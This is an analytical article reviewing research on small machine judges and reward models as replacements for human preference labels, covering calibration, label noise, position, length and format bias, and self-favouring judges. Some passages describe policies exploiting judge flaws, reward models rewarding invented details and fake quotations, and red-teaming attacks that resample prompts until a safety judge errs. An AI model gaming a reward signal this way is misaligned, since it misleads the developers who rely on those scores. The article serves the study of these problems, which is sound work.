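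They call the weight well calibrated because it always lies between 0 and 1, but so does any badly calibrated probability. Their own examples show it both working and failing. In one pair, both answers read "You're welcome," so the human preference means nothing, and the weight is 0.03. In another, the user wants to get away with not paying taxes. One reply says to download something from a browser, and the other gives a web address for it. The judge disagreed with the human for no obvious reason, and the weight is 0.9999.

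The most striking comparison is between the weighted method and a policy trained on every human label in the dataset. The weighted method trained the judge on human labels for 30% of the pairs, then trained the policy only on the judge's labels for the other 70%.

| Data | OPT-1.3B, all human labels | OPT-1.3B, judge trained on 30% | Qwen 7B, all human labels | Qwen 7B, judge trained on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
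| Harmless | 69.2% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Helpful | 70.2% | 72.7% | 58.5% | 70.8% |
| Both combined | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.7% | 75.2% |
| Reddit summaries | 54.2% | 59.5% | 63.4% | 64.4% |

With human labels on only 20% of the pairs, the method scored 70.3%, against 69.7% with human labels on all of them. The abstract presents this as outperforming human annotation. A gap of 0.6 points is a tie, particularly since each score comes from a single training run, as Afzali and colleagues acknowledge. They split the test prompts into three parts, and scores typically varied by two to four points between parts, but this doesn't measure how much scores would vary between training runs.

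### Do such labels really beat human ones?

Most of Tao and Li's figures also come from single runs. They retrained only the smallest policy, using five random splits of the data. It averaged 4.81 with the judge's labels and 4.67 with human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. If the reported variances are correct, single runs scatter by about 0.35 around their average, and chance could easily produce the difference between the two five-run averages. The scores for the four judges and the human labels, from 4.52 to 4.91, all fit within that scatter.

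The policies trained on human labels show how large it is. In the test with different splits, the policy with about 94,000 human labels scored 4.37 and the one with 50,000 scored 4.63. Extra labels from the same people should not have made the policy worse. Winning all seven rows of the first table is still some evidence, but weaker than seven separate wins would be, because all seven policies learned from one set of labels by one judge. Two other tiny judges gave the smallest policy 4.55 and 4.87, one below the human result and one above it.

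This problem is bigger in Afzali and colleagues' paper. For OPT-1.3B on the combined data with human labels, they report 71.5% in their comparison of policy sizes and 64.4% in their comparison of confidence cut-offs, though both figures seem to describe the same experiment. The weighted method scored 69.9%, which is lower than the first figure but higher than the second.

On these measures, there is decent evidence that the judge's labels are as good as human labels, but little evidence that they are better. Even a tie is surprising, since the judge has only 125 million parameters and agreed with people on just 60.6% of the pairs it labelled. The best clue comes from Tao and Li's strangest result, in which they trained a policy only on the other 39.4% of pairs, where the judge's label contradicts the person's. The untuned model had a gold reward of about 2.2. Training on all the judge's labels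 raised it by 2.61, and training on only the contradictory ones raised it by 1.79.

Supervised fine-tuning probably explains much of that. Before DPO, the policy learns to imitate the chosen answers, and almost any answer in the dataset beats what an untuned model writes. Even the answers people rejected have an average gold reward of 4.23. When Tao and Li left out the imitation stage, the gain from the judge's labels fell from 2.61 to 1.61, and the gain from human labels fell from 2.41 to 1.55. They did not report results for imitation without DPO, so it is unclear how much of the 1.79 imitation alone would have produced.

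It can't be the whole story, because of a control in Tao and Li's appendix. They took the human labels and flipped 39.4% of them at random, so that the labels were wrong exactly as often as the judge's but without any pattern. If fine-tuning did all the work, the pattern of the errors wouldn't matter. It mattered a lot, as the gold rewards show:

| Training pairs | Judge's disagreements | Random flips |
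|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only labels that match the human | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only labels that contradict the human | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Training on randomly flipped labels alone made the model worse than no training at all. Random flips differ from the judge's errors in which pairs they affect. Where the judge contradicted people, the answer people chose had an average gold reward of 5.53 and the judge's pick had 5.17, so the two were nearly equal in quality. Across the whole dataset, the chosen answers lead the rejected ones by about 1.5. A random flip therefore often trains the policy to prefer a clearly worse answer, while most of the judge's disagreements are over answers of similar quality.

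The disputed pairs were hard for GPT-4 too. Tao and Li asked it ten times about each of 100 such pairs, and the more common answer made up 66% of the ten on average. Ten coin tosses would give an average of 62%, so GPT-4 was barely more consistent than a coin. On pairs where the judge and the human agreed, the average was 84%.

### Noisy humans or a forgiving yardstick?

Tao and Li attribute the tie to noise in the human labels. The gold reward model scored the judge's choice higher on 44.3% of the disputed pairs, which they interpret as the judge beating human judgement in nearly half of those cases. In one example, the question was which vegetables have the most health benefits. The crowdworker preferred a reply that asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients, while the judge preferred one that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage.

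Crowdworkers make mistakes, which explains why replacing their labels does so little harm, but not why the judge's labels would produce a better policy. When the judge and the human disagreed, the judge's pick was better in 44.3% of cases, and the human's was at least as good in the other 55.7%. By the gold reward model's scores, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers is about 1.5 points with the human labels and about 1.2 with the judge's. A policy trained on the judge's labels should therefore end up slightly worse than one trained on the human labels.

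Another possibility is that the judge helps by choosing pairs. In the "match" row of the table above, every label in both columns is a human label. The only difference is that the judge selected the pairs in one column, and Tao and Li drew them at random in the other. The judge's pairs scored 4.78 and the random pairs 4.57. That gap is within the variation between single runs, but it fits what Afzali and colleagues found when they kept only confident labels. Their comparison with human labels doesn't test this possibility fully, because they didn't weight the human labels. If weighting human labels by the judge's confidence worked just as well, the small model would be valuable as a filter, but its labels would have no advantage over human ones.

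The gold reward can register bad labels, since the random flips clearly affected it. But a gold reward model learns its preferences from preference labels too, and a judge with the same preferences will look good whether or not people share them. In the vegetable example, the gold reward was 6.82 for the list and 3.25 for the question. Afzali and colleagues print a similar case, in which a user asks how to keep a nature journal. Their gold reward model gives 15.44 to a reply with instructions and −7.88 to one that asks what kind of journal the user wants. Perhaps most users would agree. But if the gold reward model scores clarifying questions low in general, it will favour any judge that does the same. And if both favour headings and bullet points, the false line in answer B of the painkiller example won't lower the policy's score.

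Results from Afzali and colleagues give some support to this worry. They found that Tao and Li's kind of judge agreed with people 52.1% of the time on the combined HH-RLHF data, hardly better than guessing. The same small model, trained as an ordinary reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, reached 63.8% in half the training time. Yet four OPT policies trained on labels from the 52.1% method averaged 61.2% on a measure that compares each policy with a supervised fine-tuned model, while human labels gave 59.9%. Because the comparison model has already had supervised fine-tuning, that step can't explain the result. If nearly random labels do as well as human ones, the score doesn't track human preferences very closely.

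The 52.1% may understate how well Tao and Li's method works; they reported 60.6%. The later experiment used fewer human labels and made five passes over them instead of one. As described, its judge also compares the plain probabilities of the two answers. If it doesn't first divide them by the saved copy's probabilities, its rule is cruder than Tao and Li's and favours short answers.

Afzali and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare answers, and the results mostly supported confidence weighting. But GPT-4's judgements sometimes contradicted the gold reward on how unweighted machine labels compare with human ones. For example, 13-billion-parameter OPT policies were trained on HH-RLHF with IPO, a variant of DPO meant to reduce overfitting. Under the gold reward, the policy trained on labels from Tao and Li's method had a win rate of 62.8%, against 58.2% for the one trained on human labels. Under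 GPT-4 the order reversed, with win rates of 33.5% and 43.7%, and both policies did worse than the answers they were compared with.

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing the policies against different baselines. One policy started from a model fine-tuned to imitate the judge's picks, and the other from a model fine-tuned to imitate the human picks. If each policy was scored only against its own starting model, a worse starting model made a high score easier to get. Some of the starting models were very poor. When asked to summarise a Reddit post about a cheating boyfriend, one wrote only "You are an assistant specialized in summarizing user-generated content."

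Neither study had people compare the finished policies. A few hundred human comparisons would have cost little compared with the training, and would have been more informative than a third gold reward model.

### The gap in reward modelling

An earlier and better-known experiment came to a gloomier conclusion. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people will be able to supervise models more capable than themselves. Since such models did not exist to experiment on, the OpenAI team had small models supervise large ones. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on the result. To find the ceiling, they trained the same large model on correct labels. Then they calculated how much of the performance gap the large model had recovered:

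$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{large model on weak labels}-\text{small model}}{\text{large model on correct labels}-\text{small model}}$$

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 70%. If the large model trained on the small model's labels is right 62% of the time, it has recovered a fifth of the gap.

It is reasonable to expect more than zero, because a large model has already learned a great deal about what makes an answer good, and the labels only need to point it in the right direction. A 125-million-parameter judge is probably unreliable on whether paracetamol protects the stomach. If its mistakes on medical questions look random, a large policy that has learned the correct answer might adopt "prefer the accurate answer" as the rule that fits most of the labels. But if the judge always picks the longer answer, the policy can learn that rule instead, since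 it fits the labels better.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the performance gap, and nearly 80% with an extra loss term that encouraged confident predictions. The models recovered much less in reward modelling, where they had to predict the human preferences in ChatGPT's training data. The large models still beat their small supervisors, but Burns and colleagues describe the recovery as particularly poor, and none of their fixes came close to closing the gap. They expect plain RLHF to scale badly to superhuman models. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that models rarely recovered more than 20% of the gap in reward modelling. It uses the same three kinds of task and describes the results in very similar terms, so the figure probably restates the OpenAI result and shouldn't count as a replication.

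Tao and Li reply that Burns and colleagues studied easier outputs (a score or a category) and never trained the large model to write answers. They also object that accuracy at predicting human preferences is a questionable test, because those preferences are noisy, and the gap disappears when one looks at the answers a trained policy writes.

The reply has some support, because Lee and colleagues also found that a reward model about five points less accurate could produce an equally good policy. But noise alone does not explain the gap. Random mistakes in the test labels move all three accuracies towards 50% in the same proportion, so the share recovered stays the same. The reply is stronger if crowdworkers have consistent quirks. A large model trained on human labels would learn those quirks and score well on the test, while a model trained on a small judge's labels would miss some of them.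 Part of the measured gap would then reflect quirks that nobody needs a model to learn. Tao and Li did not show this, and the model they used in place of human test labels had itself learned from preference labels.

Both results could be right for their own settings. The OPT policies wrote poor answers before training, and a judge that gets the easy pairs right can improve a poor policy a lot. A very capable policy seldom writes an obviously bad answer, so most of its pairs would be close, and these small judges are little use on close pairs. Some of Afzali and colleagues' data fit this explanation. With Qwen policies on HH-RLHF, the weighted method's lead over human labels shrinks as the policy grows, from 9.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 7.3, 4.1 and then 1.8 at 14 billion. On Reddit summaries it shrinks from 8.5 to 1.8. With OPT policies, the lead on Reddit summaries falls from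 5.8 points at 1.3 billion parameters to −0.4 at 13 billion, but on HH-RLHF it follows no such trend. A handful of single runs can't establish whether there is a trend. None of these studies shows the method working for a policy close to the most capable models of 2026.

### Human labels, spread further

A small judge of this kind reduces the number of human labels needed, but it still learns which answers people prefer from those labels, beyond what it picked up in pretraining. In Tao and Li's test with the fewest human labels, people labelled 6,250 of the 100,000 pairs and the judge labelled the rest, or 15 pairs for each human label. At Lee and colleagues' estimate of 67 cents per human label, 6,250 labels cost about $4,200, while having people label all 100,000 pairs would cost $67,000.

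The benefit of buying more human labels seems to level off early. Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M as a judge on different shares of the combined HH-RLHF data. Its agreement with people was 56.7% with about 7,000 labels, 61.9% with about 21,000 and 62.2% with about 35,000. Increasing the judge's size from half a billion to 7 billion parameters raised average agreement only from 62.5% to 65.7%. Using a judge gave better results than training the policy directly on the available human labels at every split they tested, which is probably the most useful finding here for a developer on a budget.

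The judge also passes on any slant in the labels it was trained on. Afzali and colleagues varied the mix of labels used to train the judge, while always training the policy on an even mix of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. With a balanced judge, the policy scored 63.6% on helpfulness and 60.5% on harmlessness. Helpfulness fell to 60.5% when four fifths of the judge's labels were about harmlessness, and harmlessness fell to 56.1% when four fifths were about helpfulness. In another test, they added deliberately reversed labels, which favoured harmful answers, to the judge's training data. Raising the share of these labels from 5% to 20% cut the policy's score on harmless prompts from 69.3% to 65.1%, and from 70.1% to 62.2% with Tao and Li's method. Confidence weighting reduced the damage but can't remove it, because a judge trained on bad labels can be confident and wrong. The developer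 therefore has to keep some human labels out of the judge's training and use them to check and correct it.

The human labels also go out of date as the policy changes. All the results so far come from fixed sets of answers similar to those the judge had trained on. Afzali and colleagues also had the policy, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, write new answers throughout training for the half-billion-parameter judge to label. The policy scored 55.1% on HH-RLHF and 46.2% on Reddit summaries, so on summaries it ended up worse than it started. When a publicly available reward model of about the same size replaced the judge, the policy scored 85.3% and 66.9%, so the judge's size was evidently not the obstacle. Afzali and colleagues blame the mismatch between the answers the judge had trained on and the ones the policy was now writing, and they suggest updating the judge continuously. For a judge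 that learns from human labels, that means paying people to label the new answers too.

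## Measuring how well the judge agrees with people

A developer can check a judge before training by having people label some of the same pairs and counting how often the judge and the people choose the same answer. This audit costs little compared with training, but the result is easy to misread, mainly because human labels contain mistakes too.

### Running the audit

The pairs should use the prompts that training will use, with answers written by the policy, because a judge can do well on a standard dataset and badly on the answers it will have to score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained several reward models for a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, using a stronger reward model's verdicts in place of human ones. The reward model trained only on a standard dataset ranked 76.2% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs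 written by the policy. The one trained only on the policy's own answers ranked 63.0% of the dataset's pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly, so choosing between the two by their accuracy on the dataset would select the one that does worse on the policy's answers.

The judge should also run in this test exactly as it will in training, including the format of its reply. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, changed only whether a judge gave its verdict as a bare digit or inside a JSON object, a structured text format. The two versions gave the same verdict on 47.2% of 500 pairs.

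Suppose the judge picks the same answer as a person on 280 of 400 pairs. The agreement rate is 70%, and its 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{400}}\approx 0.045$$

The true rate plausibly lies between 65.5% and 74.5%. With three human labels per pair, the audit would cost about $800 at the 2023 price of 67 cents a label. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many pairs.

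That is enough to reject a bad judge, but often not enough to choose between two decent ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its reward models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters agreed with people on 71.0%, 75.6% and 81.2% of an internal test set. On 400 pairs, the gap between the first two would be about the size of the margin of error. (Testing both on the same pairs helps somewhat.)

A single average can hide large differences between topics, but splitting the results by topic leaves fewer pairs in each group and so widens the margin of error. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model predicted the human choice on 70.8% of maths pairs and 57.3% of coding pairs. With only 195 coding pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so the model's accuracy on code was barely distinguishable from chance.

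Raw agreement also depends on how often two labellers would match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each side kept its overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. When the order of the answers is random and ties aren't allowed, $p_e$ is about 0.5, so 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.4. Kappa matters more when one verdict dominates. If the judge and the people both call 90% of answers harmless, they would agree on 82% by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), two annotators both used a single verdict for all 400 items they checked. Agreement was 100%, but kappa was undefined because the items included no exceptions to test them on.

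The developer can use the same 400 pairs to check whether the judge is calibrated, by grouping them by the judge's confidence and comparing the average confidence in each group with how often the judge agreed with people. Suppose the judge was about 90% confident on 100 pairs and agreed with people on 79, and was about 70% confident on the other 300 and agreed on 201. The gaps are 11 and 3 points, and weighting them by the number of pairs gives an expected calibration error of 5 points.

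A judge with a low calibration error can still make confident mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that gives the probability that an answer is harmful. Its calibration error on one human-labelled test was only 1.4 points, yet it confidently rated 30 of the 267 harmful answers as harmless.

### The ceiling set by human noise

Even a judge that always chose the better answer would not reach 100% agreement, because people sometimes choose the worse one. (For questions of taste, "better" can only mean what most of the relevant people would choose.) Let $q$ be the share of human labels that are right and $j$ the share of the judge's labels that are right. With two answers to choose from, the judge and the person agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the agreement rate is

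$$a = jq+(1-j)(1-q)$$

With human labels right 75% of the time, a judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with them on 0.675 + 0.025 = 70% of pairs. A perfect judge gets 75%. Turning the formula around gives the judge's accuracy:

$$j=\frac{a+q-1}{2q-1}$$

The 125-million-parameter judge in the previous section agreed with people on 60.6% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Errors in the human labels can make this figure lower than the judge's true accuracy. If 75% of the labels were right, and the judge's errors were independent of the labelling errors, the judge was right about 71% of the time.

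The correction also magnifies uncertainty. At $q=0.75$ the denominator is 0.5, so a margin of 4.5 points on the agreement rate becomes 9 points on the judge's accuracy. An audit of 400 pairs with 70% agreement therefore puts the accuracy between 81% and 99%. Label noise also makes a well-calibrated judge look overconfident, since when it is rightly 90% confident, its choice will match a single human label only 70% of the time. When the labels are nearly clean, the correction has little effect. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same formula to machine labels that matched human ones on 97.5% of 3,212 samples, where a measured accuracy of 90% would become 88%.

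Nobody can observe $q$ directly, but how often two people agree on the same pair helps us estimate it. If their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is 62.5% when $q$ is 0.75. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, cites agreement of 60–75% as a comparison for its own annotators. That range implies that 72–85% of labels are right, which would put the tiny judge's accuracy between 74% (if 72% of labels are right) and 65% (if 85% are).

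A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. *UrbanAlign* (2026), a study of how people rate street photographs, randomly splits the labellers of each pair into two groups, compares the groups' majority choices, and averages the agreement over 100 splits. The procedure is sensible, but the paper calls the result a ceiling, and a good enough judge could exceed it. If two people are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, while a perfect judge agrees with either of them on 75%. A judge that matches people only as often as they match each other is about as good as one more labeller and can still improve.

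Collecting several labels per pair raises the highest agreement a judge can reach. The majority of three independent labellers, each right 75% of the time, is right 84% of the time, and the 90% judge would agree with it on 77.5% of pairs. Spending 1,200 labels on 1,200 different pairs, rather than on 400 pairs with three labels each, would estimate the judge's accuracy slightly better, to within 5 points instead of 6. But the developer would need to know the labellers' accuracy $q$ already, and estimating $q$ takes repeated labels on the same pairs.

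### How much people agree

Published agreement rates vary widely, partly because researchers calculate them differently. *TaP*'s annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), crowdworkers agreed on 73.2% of labels in the second round, about the same as the 73–77% mentioned earlier for Reddit summaries.

Agreement looks much worse in MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 pairs, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. Jha found that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, a count that seems to treat a tie as a third verdict. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26.3% of the annotations are ties and that B wins 1.78 times as often as A. Random verdicts in these proportions would match on about 36% of pairs, so kappa is roughly 0.21. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268, using a weighted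 kappa that penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

Some datasets have far higher reported values. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after its developers kept only the three most similar ratings out of up to five and had people review the rest of the work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 over 40,476 samples. Careful review can remove real mistakes, but dropping outlying ratings raises kappa whether or not they were wrong. Auditing against labels cleaned this way also overstates the judge's agreement with people, because some of the disagreement on hard cases has been removed.

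Agreement also depends on who the labellers are. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Three judges from two companies all agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This is a single-author preprint, and the cause is unknown. Still, for the painkiller question it would matter a great deal whether "human agreement" meant agreement with crowdworkers or with pharmacists.

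Some labels may not reflect any stable preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If those annotators had only added random noise, removing them should have changed fewer verdicts.

### When judge and labeller make the same mistakes

The noise correction assumes that a judge is no more likely to be wrong on pairs where the person was wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) sets out a more general correction that also requires the judge's verdict to be independent of the human label, given the right answer. This condition will often fail because some pairs are harder than others, even when the judge and the person share no biases.

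Suppose half the pairs are easy, and the judge and the labeller are each right on 95% of them. On the hard half, each is right 55% of the time. Both are then right on 75% of pairs overall, and they agree on 70.5%. Putting $q=0.75$ into the formula gives an accuracy of 91% for the judge, 16 points too high. A developer who instead estimated $q$ from the agreement between two such labellers would get 82% for both the labellers and the judge, still seven points too high.

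A bias shared by the judge and the labeller also makes agreement a misleading measure of accuracy. If both pick the long painkiller answer because it looks thorough, the audit counts their agreement as a success. Without the independence assumption, and with human labels still right 75% of the time, 60.6% agreement is compatible with any judge accuracy from 36% to 86%. Accuracy is 36% if the judge repeats every human mistake and adds many of its own, and 86% if it is right on every pair that the human got wrong.

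Machine judges' errors can overlap. Lee, Moon and colleagues found that Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier, also missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. If the two judges' errors were independent, it would have missed about three. A second judge is therefore a poor substitute for a person in an audit. Asking the same judge twice is no better, since a judge can be both consistent and biased. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, cite two commercially deployed judges that had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but still strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

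### Labels that only look human

A more basic problem is that a "human" label may have come from a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 404 Media, 22 September 2026) reports that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Contractors on such projects rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, among other tasks. One said colleagues used AI "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox spoke to, said it prohibits this and immediately removes anyone it catches. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

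A few anonymous accounts can't show how common this is, although an internal document mentioned projects with more than 10,000 contractors. The dismissals can't either, because a careful cheat could easily go unnoticed. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work, and their instructions forbid AI detectors as unreliable.

Suppose the judge agrees with real people on 70% of pairs and with the contractors' chatbot on 90%, close to the rate at which models agreed with each other in *TaP*. If one label in ten secretly comes from the chatbot, the agreement measured in an audit rises to 72%. If one in ten comes from someone clicking at random instead, it falls to 68%. Both shifts are smaller than the margin of error on 400 pairs, so the developer wouldn't notice either.

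Honest labellers can be unreliable too when they have too little time. Fortune (2023) quoted a former rater of Google's Bard chatbot who said raters could get two minutes for something that took 15 to verify. An audit of factual answers needs at least some labels from people with the knowledge and time to check the answers.

### When the answers change

Even a careful audit covers only the kinds of answers it includes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) examines this problem in red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Earlier tests had found that judges of harmfulness agreed closely with people. Schwinn and colleagues used five attack methods on four open models and compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. They wrote 2,370 of the labels themselves and hired people who had first passed a ten-example quiz to write the rest.

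On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip. Their accuracy also varied with the model under attack. One judge was right on 45% of a Llama model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of a Gemma model's.

The paper's title overstates the problem. To save money on labelling obvious refusals, the team kept only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. An exact copy of that judge would flag every answer in the balanced sample and score 50%, however well it did on ordinary answers. All four judges tested also date from 2024.

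But training selects answers in a similar way, because the policy learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that don't deserve it. Selection can quickly expose a judge's rare mistakes. One of the attacks, for example, makes small random changes to a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would flag about ten in 10,000 tries, and one is enough to count as a successful attack. In one comparison, this attack looked the most effective until Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms, after which it came last.

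The judge can also change, since companies release new versions. A new version is much cheaper to deal with because the human labels on the old answers remain usable. Lee, Moon and colleagues rescored 4,324 items with a new version of Jev for 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2–99.3% of items, depending on the dataset. The new version confidently passed 29 harmful answers, compared with 30 for the old one.

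### Accurate scores that barely differ

Agreement depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap. Suppose one reward model gives the two painkiller answers 0.5 and −0.5, and another gives them 0.05 and −0.05. Both rank A first, but the second pushes the policy towards A only a tenth as hard.

Multiplying every score by ten would fix that example, so Razin and colleagues first put all their reward models on the same overall scale. The models then differ in how well they separate the answers that a particular policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measured this by reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the policy's mean reward on that prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount has a lower bound that scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so the bound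 doubles when the variance falls to an eighth.

In their experiments they also took the gold reward and squeezed its scores together without changing any ranking:

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
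| Reward model trained on the standard dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward has perfect accuracy but improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

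A reward model with high variance can still be a poor one, because it can score answers far apart but in the wrong order. Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several policies. The one with the lowest benchmark accuracy had the highest variance for every policy, and training raised its own score the most, but without a matching rise in the gold reward. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy, so a single leaderboard isn't enough to choose one.

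With little work, an audit can have the judge score about ten answers to each prompt and record how much the scores vary. This spread matters most when the score itself is the reward. It matters less for DPO with hard labels, which ignores the size of the judge's preference, and for best-of-N sampling, where the model writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score, so only the ranking affects the result.

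## Systematic errors that a judge brings in

Suppose people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, and a careless labeller flips one label in five at random. The 80% becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A reward model trained on those labels learns a reward gap of 0.75 instead of 1.39, but it still puts the better answer first. The flips shrink every lead in the share of labels by 40%, and the developer can detect it as reliably as before by buying about 2.8 times as many labels.

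Suppose a judge makes no random slips but adds 1.0 to the reward of any long, well-formatted answer. In the painkiller example, people choose the short, correct answer A 62% of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.5. The judge's bonus for B, the page-long answer, changes the gap to −0.5, so the judge prefers B 62% of the time, however many labels the developer collects. With ten labels on the pair, A wins the majority about one time in eight, and with 100 labels, less than one time in a hundred. Extra labels only make the reward model more likely to rank B above A, even though B contains the false line about the stomach.

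Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that adding a few human labels doesn't help much either. If one label in ten comes from a person and the rest from this judge, B still wins 60% of the time. Human labels would have to outnumber the judge's for A to come out ahead, unless the developer uses the human labels in a statistical correction.

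The reward model can learn a judge's error only if the error correlates with something in the prompt or the answer, such as length, headings, tone or style. It can't learn an error that depends only on the order in which the judge read the two answers, because that order isn't in its input.

### Answer position

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of machine judges, described position bias among other flaws. Querying the judge on the same pair in both orders tests for this bias. In the earlier invented example, the judge gave A 80% when A came first and 40% when it came second. As log-odds, which are on the same scale as reward gaps, these are 1.39 and −0.41. Half the distance between them, 0.90, is the advantage this judge gives an answer for coming first. The midpoint, 0.49, is its preference for A with the effect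 of order removed.

A position bonus can be almost as big as the length bonus above and do far less damage. If the order is random, the bonus helps A as often as B, so it weakens the labels in much the same way as random flips. It becomes dangerous when the order is correlated with something else, for instance when a script always puts the newer policy's answer second. Averaging the judge's scores over both orders removes that risk.

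Smaller judges seem to have more position bias. In tests by Lee and colleagues, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped in 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so in 56%. Those models are from 2023, but the commercial judges that Lyu and Rahmani cite also had this bias.

### Length and format

A preference for length is harder to call an error, because people have it too. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) estimates that a rule of picking the longer answer reproduces about 57% of human choices in two large public datasets. Some of this preference is deserved, since a longer answer can hold more information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 57% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.3. A judge that gives the longer answer a bonus of 1.0 would pick it over an otherwise equal answer 73% of the time, and the extra 16 percentage points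 are the part of the preference that people don't share.

A developer can measure length bias by sampling many answers to each prompt and correlating their rewards with their lengths. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this for five reward models with 64 answers per prompt. On open-ended prompts, an older model built on DeBERTa had a correlation of 0.17. The four recent models ranged from −0.06 to 0.13, so one of them tended to give slightly higher rewards to shorter answers.

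The same reward models look much worse when all the answers are pooled, with an average correlation strength of 0.32. But pooling means comparing answers to different prompts, which training never does.

Selecting answers for high reward favors longer ones even when reward and length are only weakly correlated. At a correlation of 0.13, length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in reward. But if rewards and lengths both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring answer out of 64 has a reward about 2.3 standard deviations above average and an expected length about 0.3 standard deviations above average. Reinforcement learning can increase length further, because the policy learns to write answers that were rare before.

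Format needs a different test, because headings and bullet points usually come with extra length. The developer can change one feature of an answer while keeping its length the same, then compare the scores. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Wang and colleagues (2026) that did this with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. Of the 17 features tested, the reward model rewarded 10 that a leading language model judged negatively, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details, and a made-up quotation from a named official. Because the comparison was with another machine judge, it doesn't prove that people would object to all ten, though probably nobody would want the fake quotation.

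### Its own text and its family's

Zheng and colleagues also raised the possibility that judges favour their own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that the better a model was at telling its own text from other text, the more it preferred its own. A later explanation doesn't depend on recognition. Judges tend to give higher marks to text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it, and a model's own writing is predictable to it. If that is right, changing the judge helps only when different text is predictable to the new judge.

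Two papers from late summer 2026 give very different impressions of how serious self-favouring is. In August, *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI's o1 clearly favoured its own work. In late 2024, the researchers had o1 write feedback on 90 student answers from a beginners' programming course, and nine teaching assistants wrote another 270 messages. Three of the researchers scored all the feedback without knowing who had written it, giving o1 an average of 8.5 out of 10 and the assistants 7.9. When o1 scored the same messages, it gave its own feedback higher marks than the researchers had and the assistants' feedback lower marks, so the difference can't be explained by leniency alone, which would have raised both.

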